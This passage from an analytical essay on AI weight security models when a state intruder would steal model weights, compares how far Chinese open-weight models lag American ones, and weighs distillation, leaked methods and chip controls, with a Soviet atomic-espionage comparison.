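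A thief who takes every model gains 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 20 = 2.9 per theft on average, so its access is worth 2.9 / (1 − S). For a thief who takes only decisive models, access is worth 2 / [1 − P + 0.1 × (P − S)]. The last column gives the chance that a thief following the better policy gets at least one decisive model before losing access.

| Stealth | Persistence | Value of taking everything | Value of waiting | Chance of getting a decisive model |
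|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.9 | 4.1 | 12.5 | 53% |
| 0.3 | 0.5 | 4.1 | 3.8 | 14% |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 29 | 20 | 53% |
| 0.95 | 0.9 | 58 | 21 | 69% |

When a theft usually ends the thief's access but lying low is fairly safe, waiting is worth three times as much as taking everything. If persistence while lying low falls to 0.5, the thief does slightly better by stealing whatever it can before someone finds it. If thefts rarely expose the thief, it has no reason to wait.

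Setting stealth at 0.95 and persistence at 0.9 is a little odd, because it means that stealing makes the access more likely to survive. That could happen if an active intruder maintains its access better than an idle one, but stealth should normally be no higher than persistence. Taking everything still wins when both are 0.9.

With these values for the models, waiting is the better choice if the thief is more than about 1.5 times as likely to lose its access through a theft as through a period of lying low. This threshold falls as the value of the decisive model rises. It is 3.5 times if the model is worth only 5, and 1.1 times if it is worth 100.

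The example also supports the critics' complaint about averages. With stealth at 0.3 and persistence at 0.9, a thief who takes everything steals the first model it sees and has a 14% chance of ever getting a decisive one. If the same thief waits, any theft comes at the fifth model on average, but the chance of getting a decisive one rises to 53%. The developer is then much more likely to lose a decisive model, even though the longer average time to the first theft makes it look safer.

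### Two objections that need different thieves

The claim that one break-in yields every later model assumes that the thief can steal repeatedly without being detected. But a state gains by waiting for the decisive model only if stealing an earlier one would probably expose the break-in. Both assumptions can't hold for the same foothold, so critics of delay shouldn't count the danger of a thief who takes many models together with the danger of one who takes very few.

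However, both thieves need high persistence. A theft can hardly make access safer, so a foothold that survives repeated thefts should also survive lying idle. Suppose stealth and persistence are both 0.9. The thief tries to steal every model and has a 53% chance of getting a decisive one. If the developer then installs better alarms that reduce stealth to 0.3, the thief waits instead and still has a 53% chance, so the alarms protect only the ordinary models.

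If the developer also lowers persistence to 0.5, by searching for idle intruders and rebuilding its systems between models, that chance falls to 14%. So the best defence against a patient thief is to remove intruders before they start stealing. The stays described in the previous section suggest that idle intruders are a realistic worry. If an idle intruder stayed as long as BRICKSTORM's operators did on average, its persistence over four months would be about 0.73, and in this example it should wait if its stealth were below about 0.6.

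Alarms help more than the formula implies if they let the developer interrupt a transfer. Axelrod and Iliev's model assumes that the attacker always gets its gain and risks only its future access. A thief saving its access for one big theft loses little if it is caught afterwards, but a lot if the developer cuts the connection when only a tenth of the file has been copied. Limits on outgoing data therefore work against patient thieves as well as impatient ones.

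A state could also keep several footholds, using one for an early theft and saving the others for the decisive model. This works only if the developer's response to the early theft leaves the other footholds in place.

### Which model is the decisive one?

In the example, the thief can recognise a decisive model as soon as it appears. In practice, even the developers disagree about when AI will automate AI research. According to the think tank IFP (2026), leaders at OpenAI and Anthropic expect full automation by 2028, while in a simple forecast by the research organisation METR, AI automates more than 99% of AI research tasks by 2032. It is also unclear from measurements whether the acceleration has begun. In Anthropic's own tests, its Mythos models were on a steeper trend than their predecessors, but as of August 2026 the research group Epoch AI had found no recent speed-up.

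A thief who misjudges which model will be decisive may strike too early. In *AI 2027*, China steals Agent-2 in February 2027, using what might be its only chance. By March, OpenBrain has Agent-3, which writes code better than any human and makes OpenBrain's algorithmic research four times as fast, up from three times with Agent-2. There may also be no clear moment when the decisive model is ready. OpenBrain never really finishes training Agent-2 and updates its weights every day, so a thief who waits another week always gets a slightly better copy.

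Spies can reduce this uncertainty. In another scenario, AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?*, China has spies in each of the leading American companies and knows what Agent-2 can do before ordering the theft. Such information is especially important if the developer keeps the model to itself, because a state without insiders might not know the model exists. The Cipher Brief's *Helping the AI Industry Secure Unreleased Models Is a National Security Priority* argues that there are strong incentives to steal these internal models. But a spy can only report on models that exist or are in training, and even the developer doesn't know whether the one after that will be far better.

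This is a problem for the defender too. Ideally, a developer would save its most burdensome security for the decisive model, just as the thief saves its access. The developer would at least see the model's test results before any spy did. But Aschenbrenner argues that protecting weights against states requires new hardware and data centre designs, which take years to develop. A developer that waited until it recognised the decisive model would start far too late.

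### What a thief gives up by waiting

An early theft can help the thief with its own research. The worked example leaves this out by giving every ordinary model the same small value. *AI 2027* has enough figures for a rough estimate of the benefit. Stealing Agent-1 in mid-2026 would have made China's algorithmic research nearly 50% faster, which adds up to about three and a half months of extra research over the seven months until February 2027.

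Suppose China could steal only once, could run the stolen model immediately, and Agent-2 tripled China's research speed as it did OpenBrain's. If it waited for Agent-2, China would then make three months of progress every month, compared with one and a half if it had taken Agent-1. In a little over two months, it would make up the progress it had lost by waiting. On these figures, China gains by waiting if the race continues after the later theft for more than a third as long as the wait.

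China's wait therefore looks sensible in the scenario, where the race goes on for most of 2027. It would have been a mistake if Agent-2 had arrived just before the race ended. The estimate probably overstates the benefit of waiting, because China has far less computing power than OpenBrain and might not get the full threefold speed-up, and because it could have used the extra research to improve its copy of Agent-1.

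A state loses much less by waiting if the early models do little for research. Aschenbrenner thought this was true of GPT-4, and a state that agreed would have lost almost nothing by not stealing it. As models take over more of AI research, a state gives up more each time it chooses not to steal one.

### Stealing before the door closes

A thief that expects security to improve has another reason to act early, but the strength of that reason depends on what it knows about the date. If the thief with stealth 0.3 and persistence 0.9 knows that its access will end after a certain number of models, it should still wait for a decisive one until the last model before the deadline, and then steal whatever is available. An announced deadline therefore leads to a theft just before the new defences are ready, rather than immediately.

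If the thief doesn't know when security will improve, any model might be the last it can steal. Even so, in this example it should keep waiting unless it thinks the developer is more likely than not to shut it out before the next model arrives. The prospect of better security can prompt an early theft, but only if the thief expects the improvement soon.

Developers have given states little reason to expect that they will soon be unable to steal weights. Hashim, in *America's sloppiness could boost China's AI race*, quotes Holden Karnofsky of Anthropic as saying in 2026 that stopping states from doing so would take "extreme" measures, which seemed incompatible in the near term with developing AI quickly. But an intruder could treat July 2027, Anthropic's published target for its hardening programme, as an approximate deadline. A successful theft would probably bring that deadline forward.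 Dean expects the US government to learn of a theft like the one in *AI 2027* within a month and to step in to help secure the developer.

An intruder can also lose its access without the developer doing anything unusual. Axelrod and Iliev argue that the more effort people put into finding software flaws, the sooner someone else will find and report the one an attacker is saving. When they wrote, this risk was low for some software. Over three years, other people had independently rediscovered only 3–5% of the flaws found in Chrome and Firefox, which implied persistence close to 1. AI models that are good at finding flaws should lower persistence, especially when defenders get to use them first, as in Project Glasswing. These models may also help attackers find new ways in, which would make losing an old one matter less and so weaken the case for waiting.

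Merging the leading American developers into one national project could also prompt an early theft. China might take the merger as a sign that the race had become serious and try to steal the weights before the project was secure. A single project could be easier to defend, because it would have one set of systems to secure instead of several, but securing them would take time.

An early theft is not always bad for the defender. In the worked example, a thief that stops waiting because it fears losing its access will probably steal an ordinary model. If the developer then finds and removes the intruder, it has lost a model worth 1 and may have saved one worth 20. The outcome is worse for the developer if the stolen model speeds up the thief's research, and worse still if the developer never notices the theft.

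## How quickly would rivals catch up without stealing the weights?

Delaying a theft adds nothing further to the lead once the rival has built an equivalent model. Critics of delay argue that rivals now reach this point very quickly. If Chinese developers are only a few months behind, a state that fails to steal a model in January may be able to download a similar one by spring.

The argument became stronger in July 2026, when the Beijing start-up Moonshot launched Kimi K3, an open-weight model (one whose weights anyone can download). *China just erased America's AI lead* (Axios, 2026) reports that K3 beat Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in tests of front-end coding. Until then, American officials and developers had taken comfort in estimates that China was six to twelve months behind. Analysts quoted in *Why China's open-weight AI model Kimi K3 is sparking anxiety* (Shen, 2026)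 thought K3 could narrow the gap to weeks.

### How far behind are Chinese models?

The newest estimate is that open-weight models trail closed ones by three months. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) found the first day a publicly available closed model had scored as high as each major open-weight model on an index of many benchmarks. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model was Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, with 337 points. Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that score 93 days earlier. By December the best closed model, Claude Fable 5.2, had 368.

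Epoch AI uses a different index and gets similar results for general ability. Between January and May 2026, it found an average lag of four months. Its October 2025 estimate was three months, according to its overview page *Open-weight models*.

In cybersecurity, the gap is wider. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that the best open-weight model in October was GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai, which scored 160. Its score fell between those of GPT-5.4 (157), released in March, and GPT-5.5 (162), released in April, so it was six to seven months behind. The leading closed models had reached 171. Some of these scores come from only a few tests.

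Two government bodies also tested Chinese models in 2026. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI, treats models like students sitting an exam. It estimates each model's ability, θ, and each question's difficulty, δ, by assuming that the model answers correctly with probability

1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

CAISI then looks for the American model with the same ability. In May, it judged DeepSeek V4 Pro to be about as able as GPT-5, which was eight months older. In July, its *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) matched the Z.ai model with GPT-5.2 in general ability, a lag of six months, and with Claude Opus 4.6 in cybersecurity, a lag of four months.

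The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) put open-weight models' lag behind the frontier in cybersecurity at four to seven months, down from six to ten months for models released in the first nine months of 2025. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* attributes the range to differences between tasks. GLM-5.2 was four months behind on short tasks that test particular skills and almost seven months behind on simulated attacks in which a model must get through a whole company network.

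Kimi K3 did better than GLM-5.2 but was still well behind the best American models in this field. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that K3 completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps in one of these simulated attacks, compared with 28.5 for the best American models. Given 41 known flaws in browser software, K3 never took full control of the target, while the best American models did so for about 20 of them.

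### Why the estimates differ

Different tests can give very different lags for the same model. There are at least four comparisons for DeepSeek V4 Pro, for example. One uses the benchmarks that DeepSeek chose to report, and another is yaroslavvb's chart *How far behind is open-source AI?*, which is based on a popular index of public benchmarks.

| Measure | Lag of DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|
| Benchmarks reported by DeepSeek | About 2 months |
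| Public index used by yaroslavvb | 2.2 months |
| AISI's short cybersecurity tasks | 5 months |
| CAISI's tests | About 8 months |

CAISI committed to its list of tests in advance, and some of the questions have never been public. Developers can train on public questions, deliberately or by accident, so a model may do better on them than on unfamiliar work. On one public mathematics test, V4 Pro scored 97% and GPT-5.5 scored 100%. On an unpublished test of translating software between programming languages, V4 Pro scored 44% and GPT-5.5 scored 78%. *How far behind are open models?*, a LessWrong post using 17 benchmarks, found the same pattern, with open models lagging by four to six months on public benchmarks and eight to ten months on private ones.

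The longer estimates are probably the better guide for a state deciding whether to steal a model, because it would want the model for long, unfamiliar work such as AI research or hacking. The Chinese models tested so far have done worst at that kind of work. However, AISI warns that its evidence on long attacks is weaker, because it has few simulated networks to test on.

The choice of dates also matters. Willison (2026) reports in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* that the model became available through Moonshot's own service on 23 October. Moonshot released the weights on 4 November. It therefore took Moonshot about two months to match Fable 5.1, which had come out 52 days before the first date and 64 days before the second. Raschka's figure had reached 93 days by December only because Raschka counts up to the present, so it rises by a day every day until a better open-weight model comes out.

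Most of these estimates compare open models with closed ones, which is slightly different from comparing China with the United States. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind, so American models aren't always near the frontier. Chinese companies have closed models too, but there is little sign that their public closed models are ahead of Chinese open ones. On Epoch AI's index, Alibaba's closed Qwen 3.6 Plus scored 149 in spring 2026, and Z.ai's open-weight GLM-5.1, released within days of it, scored 150.

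A developer may also release a weaker model than the best one it has. *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier 2026) describes how Moonshot measured the model's ability to write working exploits and deliberately reduced it before releasing the weights. Moonshot could keep the original version, and the Chinese government could ask for it. Tests of released models could therefore make China look further behind in hacking than it is.

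### How much lead can security gain?

Three and seven months are reasonable low and high estimates of the public lag. We can apply both to the earlier example, in which a thief has an unprotected model running at month 2.

| Delay to the theft | Lead gained if the lag is 3 months | Lead gained if the lag is 7 months |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 1 month | 1 month |
| 3 months | 1 month | 3 months |
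| 5 months | 1 month | 5 months |
| 12 months | 1 month | 5 months |

A thief would need two months to get a stolen model working, so even perfect security gains only one month if rivals lag by three months, and five if they lag by seven. It gains nothing if the lag is two months, as it was when K3.1 Pro matched Fable 5.1.

These figures support the objection for an ordinary released model. They also mean that stealing such a model does little harm, since the rival would have had an equivalent almost as soon without the theft. Someone who thinks the lag is two or three months should therefore be less concerned about both the theft and delaying it.

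Banerjee imagines that some states might pay more than $100 million for stolen weights, but doubts that the weights are worth much if buyers can download a model only a couple of months behind. A short lag should deter a criminal group that wants to sell the weights more than a state that wants an unreleased model for its own research.

The arrival of open-weight equivalents also limits what security can do against misuse. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report a controlled test by Epoch AI in which GLM-5.3 analyzed published Firefox security fixes that had not yet reached users. It built working attacks on six versions of the browser for about $1,000 each, and nobody had to steal anything to get that ability. AISI describes the lag as time for defenders with access to the best closed models to prepare. Guarding the weights protects that time but cannot extend it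 beyond the date when an open-weight equivalent appears.

### The models that nobody outside can test

All these measurements start when a model becomes public. The calculation of the developer's lead starts earlier, when the developer has a working model, and a thief could steal the model at any time from then on.

Suppose a developer uses a model internally for four months before releasing it, and a rival matches it three months after the release. The public lag is three months, but the rival has needed seven months from the day the developer had the model. In the example above, the most that security could gain rises from one month to five. (Any time for which the rival kept its own model private has to come off that total.)

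OpenAI and Anthropic seem to have much better models than the public can use. In November 2026, Mills drew on more than two dozen sources to report on the worries of staff at both companies in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*. The unreleased models are far stronger than the public ones, according to the summary in Raw Story's *Horror spreads as AI staffers secretly terrified new models* (2026). If safety concerns keep these models private for longer, the gap between rivals' lag behind the public models and their real lag will grow.

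"Far stronger" can't be turned into a number of months. The evidence also comes from employees at the leading companies, and nobody has comparable reports from inside Chinese ones. Still, the three-month figure is least reliable for the models most worth stealing.

Some evidence suggests that unusually large advances take longer to match. When AISI published its estimate of four to seven months, it warned that the figure did not predict how soon open-weight models would repeat the jump in hacking ability that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had made in April 2026. By mid-October, six months after the jump, the best open-weight model on Epoch AI's index still scored slightly below both models.

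### Are rivals really catching up on their own?

Rivals who don't steal the weights may still copy a model through distillation, which means training their own model on its outputs. If Chinese developers keep up this way, as American agencies allege, part of their lag is the time it takes to copy a released model, and they would be slower to match a model whose outputs they could not collect.

Observers disagree about how much of Kimi's progress came from copying. According to The Decoder, Kimi K3's poor results in hacking fit the accusations, since a copied model could look strong in general but lack some of the original's harder skills. The Chinese commentary *国模沉寂两个月，Kimi K3.1 Pro挽尊了吗？* (佘, 2026) points out that K3.1 Pro improved even after American companies had tightened their defences against copying. It also cites Moonshot's claim that K3's gains came mainly from the company's own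 changes to the architecture.

K3.1 Pro is fair evidence that Chinese developers can do more than copy. It is weaker evidence that they don't benefit from copying, because Moonshot built it by training K3 further, and any ability K3 gained from copying would have carried over. The measured lag is probably somewhat shorter than it would be without any copying.

### Would fewer chips make the lag longer?

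China has much less computing power than the United States. Bogaart and colleagues report that since 2022, 72% of the world's AI computing capacity has gone to the United States and about 10% to China. Chinese developers have made up some of the difference by renting chips in other countries. In November 2026, the US Commerce Department introduced a rule to restrict this, while American developers were cracking down on distillation. The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future as U.S. Tightens Access to Chips* describes both as attacks on methods these companies have long relied on.

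Moonshot usually leaves six months between major releases. It expects that gap to grow to twelve months or more if it loses all its overseas computing, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026), which relies on unnamed sources.

When a rival releases models less often, it takes longer on average to match each American model, even if its releases are as close to the frontier as before. Suppose a rival releases a model every six months, and each one matches the best American model of three months earlier. An American model that comes out exactly three months before the rival's next release is matched in three months. One that comes out slightly later isn't matched until the release after that, almost nine months away. The average is six months. If the rival releases a model only once a year, the wait ranges from three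 months to fifteen, and the average rises to nine.

This has already happened on a small scale. When K3.1 Pro appeared in October, it scored higher than Fable 5.1 on one widely used index but lower than Claude Opus 5.5, which Anthropic had released in September. K3.1 Pro was still the best open-weight model in early December, so no open-weight model had matched Opus 5.5 more than two months after its release.

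The calculation is too pessimistic about China in one respect. Several Chinese companies make strong models and release them at different times, so if a model narrowly misses one release, another may follow soon. Smugglers may also get around the new rule. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, mentions trade data suggesting that they moved $3 billion worth of chips to China through Malaysia. Even so, *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) includes a headline forecast that Chinese models will fall up to nine months behind. In the earlier example, a nine-month lag would mean that good security gains seven months.

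Chip restrictions and weight security therefore make each other more useful. A rival that is short of chips takes longer to build its own model, so securing the weights can preserve a lead for longer. Such a rival also has more to gain from stealing a model.

### What if AI does the research?

Once AI does most of the work of AI research, the gap in ability between a developer and its rival could grow quickly even if the lag in months stays the same. Suppose a developer builds a model that makes its research three times as fast, while a rival is three months behind. The rival builds an equivalent model three months later and gets the same speed-up. It is still three months behind, but the developer now makes as much progress in three months as it used to make in nine, so the gap in ability has tripled.

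A rival with fewer chips might not get the same speed-up. If its research became only one and a half times as fast, its lag would grow by a month every month. A model that the developer finished six months after the speed-up began would take the rival nine months to match.

The lag could also shrink. If the developer sold access to its automated researcher, rivals could use it to speed up their own work. A developer that paused to make its models safe would also give rivals time to catch up. These examples assume a constant speed-up, which is not guaranteed, but they suggest that a lag measured in 2026 is a poor guide to the lag for the decisive model, which could be longer or shorter.

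### What theft saved the Soviet Union

The first Soviet nuclear weapons allow a rare comparison between a programme that had stolen secrets and one that largely lacked them. The physicist Klaus Fuchs gave Soviet intelligence a detailed description of the American plutonium bomb in June 1945, a month before the United States tested it. The Soviet Union tested a close copy in August 1949, four years after the American test.

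In 1951, the US Congress's Joint Committee on Atomic Energy estimated that spies had saved the Soviet programme at least 18 months. The historian David Holloway, in *Stalin and the Bomb* (1994), puts the saving at a year or two. This is plausible because in September 1951 the Soviet Union tested a bomb of its own design that was lighter and more powerful than its copy of the American one.

If spying saved one to two years, the Soviet Union would have needed five or six years without it, so theft shortened the lag by between a fifth and a third. Most of the wait remained because, even with a stolen design, the Soviet Union still had to find uranium, build reactors and produce plutonium. Holloway recounts that Igor Kurchatov, the programme's scientific director, thought a stock of about 100 tonnes of uranium oxide seized in Germany had saved a year by itself.

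Stolen weights are closer to a finished bomb than to a design, because the thief only has to run them. In the earlier example, theft shortens a seven-month lag by five months, or about 70%. The Soviet case therefore probably understates how much of the lag stealing a model could remove. It is a better comparison for stolen research methods, which a rival still has to use to train a model on its own chips.

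Espionage helped the Soviet Union less with the hydrogen bomb. Fuchs had passed on American work on an early design that turned out to be a dead end, and British police arrested him before Edward Teller and Stanislaw Ulam found a workable one in 1951. The United States tested a bomb based on their idea in November 1952, and the Soviet Union tested its own version three years later. Soviet scientists seem to have worked out most of the design themselves, though historians still debate whether fallout from American tests gave them any clues.

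The Soviet Union took four years to match the American atomic bomb with a stolen design, but only three to match the hydrogen bomb, for which it had no stolen design that worked. By the 1950s it had the reactors, materials and experienced scientists that it had lacked in 1945. If AI is similar, how quickly a rival catches up will depend more on its chips and staff than on any single secret.

American intelligence badly overestimated how long the Soviet Union would take to build its first atomic bomb. In July 1949, the CIA thought the most likely date was mid-1953 and the earliest possible was mid-1950. The Soviet Union tested its bomb the following month. Analysts today have an advantage because they can download and test Chinese AI models, but only those the developers choose to release.

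## Do copied outputs and leaked ideas make guarding the weights pointless?

A rival that cannot steal a model's weights can still send the model questions and train its own model on the answers, or find out how the developer built the original and use the same methods. Critics of delay argue that guarding the weights gains little while these routes stay open, because a rival will use whichever is fastest.

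Copied outputs and leaked ideas both shorten the catch-up lag, which limits how much time security can gain. In the earlier example, a thief has an unprotected model running at month 2. If copying cuts the rival's lag from nine months to five, perfect security can gain at most three months instead of seven.

### How distillation works

In distillation, a developer sends many tasks to a stronger model, the teacher. It records the replies, discards the bad ones and trains its own model, the student, to reproduce the rest. The student learns more if the replies include the teacher's reasoning as well as its answers, which is one reason American developers now hide or summarise that reasoning.

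In the original version of the method, the student learns the probability that the teacher gives to every possible next word. If the teacher gives word w the probability p(w) and the student gives it q(w), training makes this sum as small as possible:

−Σ p(w) × log q(w)

A rival using a commercial service usually sees only the word that the teacher produced, so it can only train the student to make that word more likely. If the teacher gave one word a probability of 60% and another 30%, the student learns only about whichever word came up. In Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, Nathan Lambert, who worked on the open model Olmo 3, explains that today's distillation is therefore training on synthetic data. He describes the benefits as uneven. A developer with no training process for some skill can improve very quickly by copying it, but researchers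 have also seen a teacher's replies make a student worse.

Small models trained on a larger model's outputs perform much worse than the larger model. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) gives scores for DeepSeek's R1, a model trained to reason step by step, and for smaller models trained on its outputs.

| Model | Weights active at once | Competition mathematics (AIME) | Easier mathematics (MATH) | Graduate-level science (GPQA) |
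|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1 (teacher) | 37 billion | 80% | 97% | 72% |
| Large student | 32 billion | 73% | 94% | 62% |
| Medium student | 7 billion | 56% | 93% | 49% |
| Smallest student | 1.5 billion | 29% | 84% | 34% |

The smallest student model seems to copy its teacher fairly well on the easier mathematics test, but on the science questions it scores little better than the 25% expected from guessing.

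Reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and reward, further limits what copying can achieve. Beren (2026) explains in *Distillation Ain't What It Used To Be* that another model's attempts at a problem are a poor substitute for the student model's own. Copied text can teach the student enough to solve a few problems at the start. After that, the developer needs its own practice problems, reliable ways to check the answers, and chips.

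### What the American agencies allege

In their September 2026 advisory, the NSA, CISA and FBI accused DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai of extracting billions of tokens from versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since at least late 2024. The agencies thought the Chinese government probably knew. They said the companies evaded restrictions on Chinese users by going through resellers, and saved money by buying premium subscriptions in bulk and sharing them. The agencies called distillation the core of these companies' strategy and said it made development significantly faster and cheaper, but they did not estimate how much time it saved.

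Some of the details look wrong. The agencies say DeepSeek copied GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, among other models, between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and another model, V3. GPT-5 came out in August 2025 and Sonnet 4.5 in September, months after R1. The agencies may have had later versions of DeepSeek's models in mind, but the dates they give for the copying are still too early.

They also allege that Moonshot trained Kimi K3 on a significant amount of data from Anthropic's Fable 5. A White House adviser had made a similar accusation in July. A Moonshot employee pointed out that Fable 5 became public on 1 July and K3 launched on 15 July, and joked that training a new frontier model in 15 days would be a world record (Shen, 2026, *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*). Moonshot could have used some of Fable's outputs late in training, though it clearly did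 not build all of K3 from them in two weeks.

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), also from September, offers little support for the agencies on this point. It describes only one attempt to copy Fable, by Z.ai, and most of the Moonshot requests it traces went to Opus, an older line of models. But it gives much more detail about the scale of the copying. These are the exchanges with Claude that Anthropic attributes to each company.

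| Company | Period in 2026 | Exchanges |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | 151 million |
| Moonshot | May to July | 23 million |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | 12.1 million |
| Z.ai | 17 days in June and July | 3.4 million |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | 400,000 |

The number of exchanges had grown quickly. In February, Anthropic had accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of 16 million exchanges in total. DeepSeek's share was only about 150,000, which Lambert thought too few to make a real difference to its next model. By July, DeepSeek was sending about 80 times that many in two weeks. Lambert guessed that an exchange contained 10,000 to 25,000 tokens. If so, Alibaba collected between 1.5 and 3.8 trillion tokens in three months. Lambert had thought a tenth of that could meaningfully improve a model.

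China rejected the advisory. *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation* (Chan, 2026) quotes a foreign ministry spokesperson who attributed the country's progress to "high-level technological self-reliance and strength". Four of the accused companies, DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.ai, did not immediately comment. *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026) reports that the commerce ministry called the allegations groundless but also described distillation as common practice, including among American companies. Calling the practice common falls short of denying that it happened. The ministry also threatened to retaliate if the United States used the issue to suppress Chinese firms.

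### How much does copying help?

Epoch AI estimates that distillation might let a developer reach a given level of ability with several times less compute, but the evidence is thin. Olmo 3 beat the best open models of its size after training on a sixth as much text, but distillation was only part of how it was trained. OpenAI's "mini" models, which Epoch AI treats as distilled from larger ones, probably have several times fewer weights. People comparing answers still preferred GPT-5 to GPT-5-mini only about 56% of the time, though the mini models do noticeably worse on some other tests, especially those that require a lot of factual knowledge.

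A saving of this size would help Chinese companies but probably wouldn't be enough for them to catch up. In 2025, Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute as MiniMax and Z.ai combined.

Beren, whose own company trains on other models' outputs, thinks Chinese developers would manage well enough without American models to copy. They could pay Chinese experts to write out solutions, much as American developers pay experts through data companies, but copying a model is cheaper. DeepSeek also trained one version of R1 with reinforcement learning alone, without first showing it examples of reasoning. This method was less efficient and the model's output was a little odd, but it worked. Interconnected's *Why do some Chinese AI labs distill* similarly predicts that losing access would be a temporary setback, and would hurt start-ups more than large technology companies with plenty of their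 own data.

These arguments suggest that the agencies exaggerated when they described distillation as the core of Chinese AI development. But Chinese developers probably wouldn't have used thousands of fraudulent accounts to collect data of little value. Most likely, copying saves them money and some time, and they could replace it by spending more of both. Lambert doubts that anyone can easily estimate how many months it saves.

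If the sceptics are right, distillation is also a weaker reason to neglect weight security. Securing the weights may still gain little against a rival that would catch up nearly as fast without copying, but only because that rival is good at building models.

### Are secret methods worth more than chips?

In *Situational Awareness* (2024), Aschenbrenner argued that algorithmic secrets, the unpublished methods behind a model, would matter more than a computing cluster ten or a hundred times larger. He thought these secrets needed protection years before the weights did, because developers were already working out the methods behind future models.

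He assumed that better methods cut the compute needed for a given result by a factor of about 3.2 (half an order of magnitude) each year. On that assumption, a rival whose methods are t years out of date needs 10^(0.5 × t) times as much compute to get the same result.

| How far behind the rival's methods are | Extra compute it needs |
|---|---|
| 6 months | 1.8 times |
| 1 year | 3.2 times |
| 2 years | 10 times |
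| 4 years | 100 times |

So his figures of ten and a hundred require a lead of two to four years in methods. He did expect American developers to be years ahead if they kept their secrets, and he also counted gains from techniques that make a trained model more useful. By comparison, he guessed that export controls had tripled the cost of compute for Chinese developers.

Since then, some major advances have spread in months. Aschenbrenner had listed reinforcement learning among the breakthroughs to protect. OpenAI released o1, the first reasoning model trained this way, in September 2024, and DeepSeek published R1 and described its method four months later. Epoch AI estimates that R1 took about a tenth as much compute as o1, though its figure for o1 is speculative. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's model for predicting protein structures, within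 seven months of its release.

If rivals can work out a new method within half a year, keeping it secret gains about half a year, which by Aschenbrenner's formula is a smaller advantage than having twice the compute. A breakthrough as large as reasoning models could give a much larger advantage while it lasted. It is also hard to know how much DeepSeek worked out for itself, since OpenAI accused it of copying o1's reasoning. Aschenbrenner could reply that Chinese developers have kept up because American secrets leaked, as he predicted.

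Some evidence suggests that American developers' training recipes are not leaking in full. Epoch AI finds that MiniMax and Z.ai still use much more compute for experiments than for final training runs, and a company that had the complete recipes could skip many of those experiments. Even then, it would need perhaps three months to train the model, and the leaders would move further ahead in that time.

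Staff take methods with them when they change jobs, but they move between American and Chinese companies in both directions. American companies have an advantage in recruiting them, because OpenAI and Anthropic pay junior researchers about twice as much as DeepSeek does, even after adjusting for China's lower cost of living. Most Chinese researchers who go to American institutions stay there. Published papers help both sides, and Chinese developers now publish a lot.

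Less is known about espionage. Aschenbrenner cites the arrest of a Chinese national accused of taking important AI code from Google in 2022 and 2023, and suspects there were many similar thefts. He also quotes the investor Marc Andreessen, who assumed that China was downloading all American AI research every night. The Google case shows that code can leave a well-defended company, but it is little evidence of how much the code would speed up a rival.

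### Why guard the weights in particular?

Miles Brundage, who used to work on policy at OpenAI, accepts in *Why I'm Not a Security Doomer* (2025) that developers probably won't be able to protect most of their algorithmic secrets at a reasonable cost, because ideas spread easily. But he argues that an idea is useful only to someone who can use it to build a better model or run a model more effectively. Both require chips, which governments can control to some extent. He concludes that it still matters who has the most capable weights, and that these large, rarely handled files are easier to protect than ideas.

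He compares them to the secret keys that browsers indirectly rely on to check that a website is genuine. Billions of people depend on these keys every day, but the companies holding them keep them in heavily guarded facilities and give almost nobody access. A developer could likewise let people use a model without giving them any way to take it.

The comparison with a key leaves out distillation. A rival can train on any answer a model gives, whereas using a well-designed key reveals nothing useful about the key. Brundage replies that copies fall short. Even if DeepSeek built R1 partly from o1's outputs, R1 did worse than OpenAI's best models on various tests.

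That was in early 2025, and a White House memorandum of April 2026 still maintained that models built by unauthorised copying did not match the originals' full performance. Lebovic (2026), in *Chinese models are sometimes better, even if they're distilled*, replied that this was no longer consistently true, and gave the hacking abilities of Z.ai's GLM 5.1 as an example. A model trained on another's outputs can surpass it at some skills, because its developer can add other data and further training. But on the tests described in the previous section, the best Chinese models were still months behind in hacking, so Brundage's point holds on average, though not necessarily for every skill.

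Aschenbrenner is more hopeful about protecting ideas. Many people may know roughly how a new method works, but he thinks only dozens at each company need the details, and the company could vet and monitor them. He points to trading firms that stay ahead even though an employee could give away their methods in an hour's conversation. Brundage would also protect some secrets for a time, and both want strong security for the most capable weights. In practice, they disagree mainly about how many secrets a developer can realistically protect.

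### Models that outsiders cannot use

A rival can only start copying a model from its outputs once it has access to them. The case for guarding the weights therefore depends on whether and when the developer releases the model.

Suppose a rival would need nine months to build an equivalent model without copying, or three months after the model's release if it can copy. If the weights were undefended, the rival could again steal the model at month 2.

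| What the developer does | Rival catches up without theft | Most that weight security can gain |
|---|---|---|
| Releases the model at once | Month 3 | 1 month |
| Releases it after four months | Month 7 | 5 months |
| Never releases it | Month 9 | 7 months |
| Never releases it, but its methods leak and save the rival three months | Month 6 | 4 months |

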